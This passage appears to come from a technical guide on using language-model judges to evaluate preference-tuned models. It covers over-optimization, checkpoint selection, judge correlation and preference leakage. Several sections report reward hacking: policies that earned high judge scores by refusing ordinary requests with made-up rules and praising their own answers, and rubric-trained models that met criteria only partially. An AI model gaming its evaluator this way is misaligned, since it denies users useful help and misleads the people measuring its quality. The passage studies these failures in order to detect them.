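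Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, although this contradicted some of the researchers' other results. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, so it gave no better score at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached the same result at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so a safe level for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

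Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a policy can usefully move when its judge has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed in training, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, raising this limit takes more data rather than more optimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful $K$ by only about 2.3. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers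 and did not train a policy.

### Judges that agree with the gold standard

The gold standard in these experiments is correct by definition, and the trained judges are reward models that output a single number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used language models as both the gold standard and the trained judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. To train the judges, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

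They then trained three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge. The gold-standard score from gpt-oss-120b rose, then fell, for every policy and every size of judge. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty, which the researchers tried at four strengths with the largest judge.

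The usual validation of these judges would not have revealed the problem. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha) before policy training and what happened to the gold-standard score later.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria for each prompt | 0.897 | Fell |
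| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold standard's reasoning | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a fall, and training against the one with the lowest led to a rise. Agreement on a fixed set of answers measures how well a judge rates answers like those in the set. During training, the model keeps producing new kinds of answers, and the updates reinforce those the judge overrates.

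A judge's agreement with reference scores can be misleading even before training changes the model's answers. Some of that agreement can come from recognizing which prompts tend to get good answers, but optimization depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, where 100% means always choosing the best answer.

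Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied two thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, it recovered 61% of the possible gain, compared with 21% when it scored the same answers separately. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, but the result still supports using pairwise comparison to label training data.

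### High scores for useless answers

The last two rows of Liu and colleagues' table look like successes. The policies trained against those judges also scored well when gpt-oss-120b was the judge, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B did well on an outside benchmark, the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 scored that policy at 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparison instead of single scores.

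Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with made-up rules, and added text praising its own answer. These answers were useless to a user. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already required very low scores for answers written to manipulate the judge. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to counter this pattern, but the scores stayed high.

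A second judge's approval therefore doesn't prove quality, even when the judge is much stronger than the policy. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have shared its weakness, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection. (The next section covers how independent a second judge is.) The effect also varied, as the policies based on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. Newer judges may recognize such answers more often.

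Two features of the scores could have raised suspicion. The gold-standard score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggests that the policy had found a new strategy rather than steadily improved. The results were also too good for the size of the model. Another version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, trained against a pairwise judge, scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3. A small team whose model rivals a much larger one should read the model's answers before trusting its score.

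The example team's 60 human labels would also reveal a failure like this. People would almost always choose the baseline's answer, so the corrected win rate would drop sharply, however high the judge's win rate was.

### Two judges at every checkpoint

A team that reports only the training judge's score can't detect over-optimization, because that score normally keeps rising. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They also had three stronger models from different companies check the same answers, on 300 prompts per subject. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last or second-to-last checkpoint. With the weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the stronger models' score leveled off much earlier.

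They also looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met since the previous checkpoint. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% later. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In many of the rejected cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as by naming one of two required items.

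In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked similar training with just two judges. GPT-4o-mini scored every training answer. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, both scored the same answers to separate test prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

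The size of the gap between the two judges' scores at any one checkpoint is weak evidence of overfitting, since one judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues argue that the important sign is the scores moving in opposite directions, which a fixed bias can't cause. Under the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, a better-than-chance judge with constant error rates accepts more answers whenever the true share of good ones rises, so the scores of two such judges can move at different speeds but not in opposite directions. If they do move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates have changed. The training judge's are more likely to have changed, but Liu and colleagues' results show that the other judge's can too.

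The researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Leaving out half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. The score still fell from its peak, so the method reduced but didn't remove the need for a stopping rule.

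### When to stop

A small LoRA run doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The example team can save five checkpoints during training, let the run finish and choose between them afterwards. Suppose the judges give these win rates against the original model on the 200 development prompts:

| Share of training completed | Training judge | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 55% |
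| 40% | 61% | 59% |
| 60% | 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 100% | 70% | 51% |

The evaluation judge's score peaks at the third checkpoint. It is 4 points below that peak at the fourth checkpoint and 9 points below it at the fifth. If the errors at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 4-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the 9-point drop is about two and a half standard errors. Even allowing for some luck in the peak score, the fifth checkpoint, which the training judge rates highest, is very likely worse than the third.

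A reasonable rule is to discard every checkpoint after the evaluation judge's score clearly starts to fall, then pick the earliest remaining one whose score is close to the peak. Here, the second and third checkpoints are nearly tied, and the second has had less time to drift from the original model. At the mid-range prices given earlier, judging 200 prompts in both orders at five checkpoints costs about 12 dollars per judge. The reported win rate still has to come from the final 300 prompts and the human labels.

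Rules that need no second judge work less well. *EvalStop* (2026) compares several ways of ending reinforcement learning jobs on a shared training platform:

- Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the over-optimizing runs, and it also ended 24.7% of the healthy ones.
- Stopping every job at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs.
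- Stopping on a separate evaluation score was correct 98.3% of the time and ended only 1.5% of the healthy runs.

For long runs, *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the training score and the true score over a moving window of recent steps. The correlation should be close to 1 in a healthy run and drift towards zero or below when the training score stops reflecting quality. In the table above, it is 0.96 over the first three checkpoints and −0.98 over the last three. But three points can produce a strong correlation by chance, so this measure suits runs with dozens of evaluations.

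Mahmoud and colleagues found one promising signal that needs no judge at all. They put the scoring criteria into the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the criteria:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\ \big[\ell_{\text{without criteria}}-\ell_{\text{with criteria}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to follow the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the value peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' score. A team could try this with its judge's instructions as the criteria, but nobody has shown that it works for DPO.

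### What to count and what to read

Simple statistics can reveal some forms of over-optimization. At each checkpoint, the example team should record the average answer length and the share of answers that are refusals, alongside the counts of empty and cut-off answers recommended earlier. Refusals matter even when the training has nothing to do with safety. Liu and colleagues' policy earned high scores by refusing, and *Better Call Reward* describes legal models that exploited their reward by declining to commit to an answer. If refusals of harmless requests rise from 1% to 5%, someone should read them, whatever the win rate.

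Longer answers can satisfy a checklist without being better overall. Even with their stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The evaluation judge should therefore decide which answer is better overall, without being given the criteria used to label the training data.

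Counting finds only the faults someone has thought to look for, so the team also has to read the answers. It could draw 20 prompts at random and read both models' answers blind, as with the calibration labels. For each answer, the reader first decides whether it does what the user asked. The reader should not see the judge's reasoning, because if the judge accepted a bad excuse, its reasoning may make the excuse sound convincing.

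If a share $q$ of the answers has an obvious fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in $m$ random answers is $1-(1-q)^m$. With 20 answers, that chance is 88% if one answer in ten has the fault, but only 33% if one in fifty does. Liu and colleagues' policy used its strategy so consistently that the first few answers would have been enough to reveal it.

After the random sample, the reader can look at the answers on which the two judges disagree most and those the training judge scored highest. These answers are the most likely to contain an exploit, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as typical ways to raise a judge's score. The reader can also check for repeated openings and closings, since a phrase that raises the score on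 one prompt may raise it on all of them.

### How much of this applies to one pass of DPO

Liu and colleagues' policies had far more chances to exploit their judges than the example team's model will. Each policy generated more than a million answers over 1,200 steps, and the training judge scored them. In ordinary DPO, unlike online DPO, the judge never scores the policy's new answers, so the policy can't find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. It can still learn biases already in the labels.

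A single pass of DPO can nevertheless over-optimize a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, with seven values of DPO's $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. As the models moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell, much as in the 2022 experiments. When $\beta$ was low, and so only weakly constrained the models to stay near the reference, most of the largest models did best after about 25% of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately.

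The preference labels in that training came from people, so no judge was involved. The likely cause is that the DPO loss leaves much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Dividing the probabilities of both answers in a pair by ten doesn't change the loss, but the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared, some of which may be bad. In a small artificial example, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that DPO moved a substantial share of the probability to answers outside the data.

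In a DPO run, the training and evaluation judges' scores may fall together, since the policy is drifting away from good answers rather than towards answers the training judge overrates. The team should treat a falling evaluation score as a warning even if the training judge's score falls too.

The value of $\beta$ strongly affects over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained models for two passes over the data and found that most existing methods over-optimized when $\beta$ was 0.01, including some designed to prevent it. By default, a small team could start with 0.1 and a single pass, and still save checkpoints during training.

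The team can't rely on the DPO loss to choose between those checkpoints. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a model's loss and its win rate, or between reward accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that, in LoRA runs, the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate. A small project can instead have a judge compare the answers from each saved checkpoint for a few dollars. The paper is therefore too pessimistic for such a project when it concludes that early stopping is not an option for DPO because developers can't monitor the win rate during training.

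### Feedback reduced to one score

A project can also overfit to a judge without changing any weights. Lumer and colleagues used an optimizer to rewrite a research agent's instructions and tested what kind of feedback the optimizer needed. In the standard version, the optimizer received separate comments on whether each cited link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. In another version, the optimizer received only the combined score.

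| Feedback to the optimizer | Gain on validation questions | Gain on 120 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comments | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Separate comments, coarser scores | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Separate comments, scoring repeated three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One combined score | +0.040 | −0.021 |

With only the combined score, the optimizer either found no improvement or found one that didn't carry over to new questions. Coarser or repeated scoring made much less difference. Each row averages two runs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. A plausible explanation is that the optimizer can turn a comment like "this source doesn't support the claim" into a general rule about checking sources, whereas a score of 0.68 doesn't show what went wrong.

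DPO learns only which answer in each pair won, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to the people running the project, who change the data and settings after every evaluation. If they see only that the win rate rose from 55% to 58%, they may keep a change that merely made the answers longer. The example team can ask its evaluation judge for separate verdicts on accuracy, completeness and clarity after the overall one. The team would then see whether a change had improved completeness but reduced accuracy before building the next version on it.

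## Adding or replacing judges: what a second opinion is worth

Comparing two judges' scores during training is useful only if the judges make different mistakes. A team may also have to replace its judge because the provider withdraws it or a better one comes out. The win rate can then change even though the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the effect of replacing the judge, using answers that people had already labeled.

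### Which upgrades helped

The researchers tested two ways of upgrading the judge, using larger Qwen3 models (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and newer MiniMax models (four successive releases, from M2 to M2.7). They also tried GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, from two other developers. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
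|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead a judge) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general requests) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Each judge was compared with the next one on its path. After Holm's correction for 18 tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a significant gain, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise datasets, and none was significant even without the correction.

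The example team can't assume that a newer or larger judge is better on the team's prompts, and its 60 labels are a weak test of this. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 20% of the pairs, 60 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 16 points. That is roughly the gain on LLMBar from increasing a judge's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

Stronger judges were less biased, but swapping the order of the answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's. The team therefore still has to judge both orders after an upgrade. An upgrade can also cause failures that accuracy doesn't reveal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes one in which a judge's written reasons stay intact while its scores collapse. A team that changes judges should run both on the same saved answers and compare the spread of their scores.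 It also needs new verdicts for any older model in the comparison, as it does when a hosted judge drifts.

### Why extra votes add little

Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is an odd test of voting because it is wrong more often than right, so five independent votes should have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. But across all the repeated-vote juries, predictions that assumed independence typically missed the real accuracy by 8 to 9 points, compared with less than one point for predictions that allowed for correlated errors.

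The cost of correlation follows from the variance of an average. If $k$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $r$ between judges, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)r\big)$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

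$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Five judges whose errors correlate at $r = 0.6$ are equivalent to $5/(1+4\times0.6)$, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this above $1/r$, or about 1.7.

| Correlation | 2 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
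| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Repeated votes from one Qwen3 judge on LLMBar correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were barely more informative than one. The MiniMax judges' votes correlated less strongly, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Using judges from different developers helps less than one might expect, because they can still make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.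 Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The formula also applies only to errors that vary from item to item. Averaging more judges does not reduce a bias they all share, as happened with the six-judge panel that found false differences between essay topics.

Debate between judges has a similar problem. After Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 discussed the LLMBar pairs, their joint verdict was right 89.7% of the time, but GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%. The software also counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer and did not log them.

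### Estimating the correlation

The example team can estimate $r$ from its calibration set. For each judge, it writes 1 for every pair on which the judge disagrees with the human label and 0 for the rest. The correlation between two such columns is the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ counts the pairs both judges got wrong, $n_{00}$ the pairs both got right, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the pairs only one got wrong. With three or more judges, $r$ is the average of $\phi$ over all pairs of judges. If a judge can call a tie, the team can count it as half an error and compute an ordinary correlation.

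Suppose each judge is wrong on 15 of the 60 pairs, and both are wrong on 9 of them. Then $\phi$ is $(9\times39-6\times6)/(15\times45)$, or 0.47, and the two judges are worth 1.4 votes. The 95% interval for $\phi$ runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the judges could be worth anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7 votes. Kohli's estimates stabilized only at about 200 to 300 items.

Another way to value a second judge is to count the human labels it replaces. With the first judge alone, prediction-powered inference gives the 60 labels the precision of about 75. Averaging the two judges' verdicts first raises that to about 80. These figures assume a win rate near 50%, no ties, and errors equally common in both directions. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be 88 instead of 80. In precision alone, the second judge's actual gain of about five labels saves the team about 15 minutes of labeling.

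### When judges agree

Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each student asked the same question 50 times, and Ding measured how often the most common answer appeared. The correlation between this frequency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the test.

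The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different developers also shared some errors. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

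Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them, although independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model was confidently wrong, three language-model judges repeated its verdict 96 to 97% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Agreement is still somewhat informative, since Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% when split. A team can use disagreement to find doubtful cases but shouldn't assume that agreed verdicts are correct.

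### What panels do well

The case for panels rests mainly on Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three inexpensive models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and compared the panel with GPT-4. The judges decided whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer. Cohen's kappa with human labels was:

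| Dataset | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. Part of its lead came from the instructions GPT-4 was given, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel was barely better than its best member, which is consistent with Kohli's results.

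However, a team with few labels doesn't know which judge is best, and in this study the best panel member changed with the dataset. Using a panel avoids the risk of picking a single bad judge and reduces the effect of each judge's quirks. On one set of questions, the gap between judge and human scores had a standard deviation across the evaluated models of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

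Complicated ways of combining the judges' votes are rarely worth the effort. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) finds that simple methods often capture most of the useful signal on real benchmarks, and that larger panels use up scarce calibration labels. With 60 labels, the team should take a plain average of the votes.

### Judges that favor their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. On one of Verga and colleagues' datasets, each judge rated its own answers more generously, relative to human scores, than the other judges did. This alone doesn't establish favoritism, because a model that gets a question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer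 from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Differences in quality can also look like favoritism towards a model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied a panel in which no model judged its own answers. The obvious measure of favoritism is how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, but this correlated at 0.95 with the models' general ability. Strong families win under every judge, so a judge from a strong family appears biased even though its judgments may be correct.

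### Preference leakage

Many low-budget projects get their training data and their evaluation from the same model family, so the judge evaluates a student trained on its own answers or those of a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps the student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

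Let $w_{A,B}$ be the win rate of teacher A's student when teacher B is the judge, and let $\bar w_A$ be the average of $w_{A,A}$ and $w_{A,B}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{A,A}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{B,B}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

If two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other 40%, the score is 20%. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average scores were:

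| Relation or training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge from the same series as the teacher | 8.9% |
| Judge from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |
| Judge only marked the preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to the example team's project. Between equally good students, a bias of 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of about 52.6% under the related judge and 47.4% under the other. This bias is small, but the team is looking for a gain of only a few points. If a model related to the judge also wrote the preferred answers, the bias could be closer to that in the first row.

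Leakage scores between students of GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero for both base models. Scores were higher for smaller students and for students whose data contained a larger share of the teacher's answers. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognizes the author doesn't protect against leakage.

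*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a newer study, found no such bias. It fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models as dental hygiene coaches, using data written by Claude, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge them. If the bias had grown with the amount of Claude's data, Claude's scores should have risen relative to GPT's, but no measure showed this rise for both models. This test would miss a bias that had already reached its full size at 1,000 examples, the smallest amount tried.

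The example team can check its judge for favoritism with labels it already has. Li and colleagues compare how often the judge wrongly picks the related model's answer with how often it wrongly rejects it. In the team's 60 labels, the judge picked the new model on 8 of the 29 pairs where the human preferred the baseline (28%), and the baseline on 4 of the 31 where the human preferred the new model (13%). The 15-point gap could be chance, since its margin of error is about 20 points. Prediction-powered inference already corrects for the gap, whatever its cause.

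### Ranking models with no labels at all

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked when judges' scores alone can recover the true ranking of several models, given unlimited prompts. The answer depends on the number of grades and on two assumptions:

- Constancy means that a judge makes each kind of error equally often for every model. A weaker version allows an exception when the judge scores itself.
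- Monotonicity means that the better an answer is, the less likely the judge is to give it the lowest grade.

With two grades, such as pass and fail, one judge that meets both assumptions is enough to rank models correctly, though not to measure the gap between them. Such a judge passes more answers from the model with the higher true share of good ones, which follows from the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. If judges may favor their own answers, two judges and four models are enough.

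With three or more grades, the same scores can be consistent with opposite rankings of two models. Suppose a judge gives grades of 1, 2 and 3 to 40%, 30% and 30% of model A's answers, and to 5%, 85% and 10% of model B's. If the judge is always right, B leads with an average of 2.05 to A's 1.90. But if the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, and is otherwise right, A leads with a true average of 2.20 to B's 2.15. The team can't tell from the scores which kind of judge it has, even if it adds more prompts.

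A small project can't test constancy without labels on each model's answers, and there are good reasons to doubt that it holds. Fiedler's judges made different errors on Gemma and Qwen, and they ranked the better model lower in biology. Preference leakage also makes errors depend on where a model's training data came from. Vossler and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis that gradually relaxes the assumptions and checks whether the ranking changes. The ranking barely changed on three of five benchmarks, but on MMLU-Pro its correlation with the original fell to 0.77.

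Allowing for unknown judge errors also makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic. On GPQA, 95% intervals that allowed for these errors contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary bootstrap intervals. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the figures were only 74% and 37%. A stable ranking therefore gives some reassurance to a team with no labels, but a team with 60 labels should use them.

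### Choosing the second judge

To show whether a gain depends on the training judge's preferences, the second judge should come from a different developer than both the training judge and the model that wrote the preferred answers. The team also has to check which models wrote the preferred answers in public datasets, since these often come from several models.

Judges from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16.

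So two of the strongest judges may duplicate each other. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less similar ones. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. That search needed far more human labels than the example team has. The team could instead try three candidates on its calibration pairs, drop any that clearly does worse than the others, and pick from the rest the one whose errors overlap least with the training judge's. Even a well-chosen second judge can share a blind spot with the first, as when policies misled two judges with self-praising refusals.

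### Reporting disagreement

The judge that the team named before opening the final set stays the main one, but the team should publish both win rates and a table of the verdicts. Leaving out ties for simplicity, suppose the results on the 300 pairs are:

| | Second judge picks new model | Second judge picks baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge picks new model | 132 | 42 |
| Main judge picks baseline | 24 | 102 |

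The main judge gives the new model a win rate of 58%, and the second judge gives it 52%. They disagree on 66 pairs, so the 6-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{66}/300$, or 2.7 points, and is probably not due to chance. Someone should read the new model's 42 answers that only the main judge preferred and look for a common feature, such as length or formatting. Counting only the pairs on which the judges agree would give a win rate of 56% but leave out many of the closest cases.

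The team can keep its random sample of 60 human labels instead of concentrating them on the 66 disputed pairs. If people reject the judges' shared verdict on 15% of the other pairs, the most precise estimate of the win rate would use about 17 of the labels on disputed pairs, and a random sample already includes about 13. The team can use the same labels to correct each judge's win rate and report $\phi$ alongside the two corrected figures.
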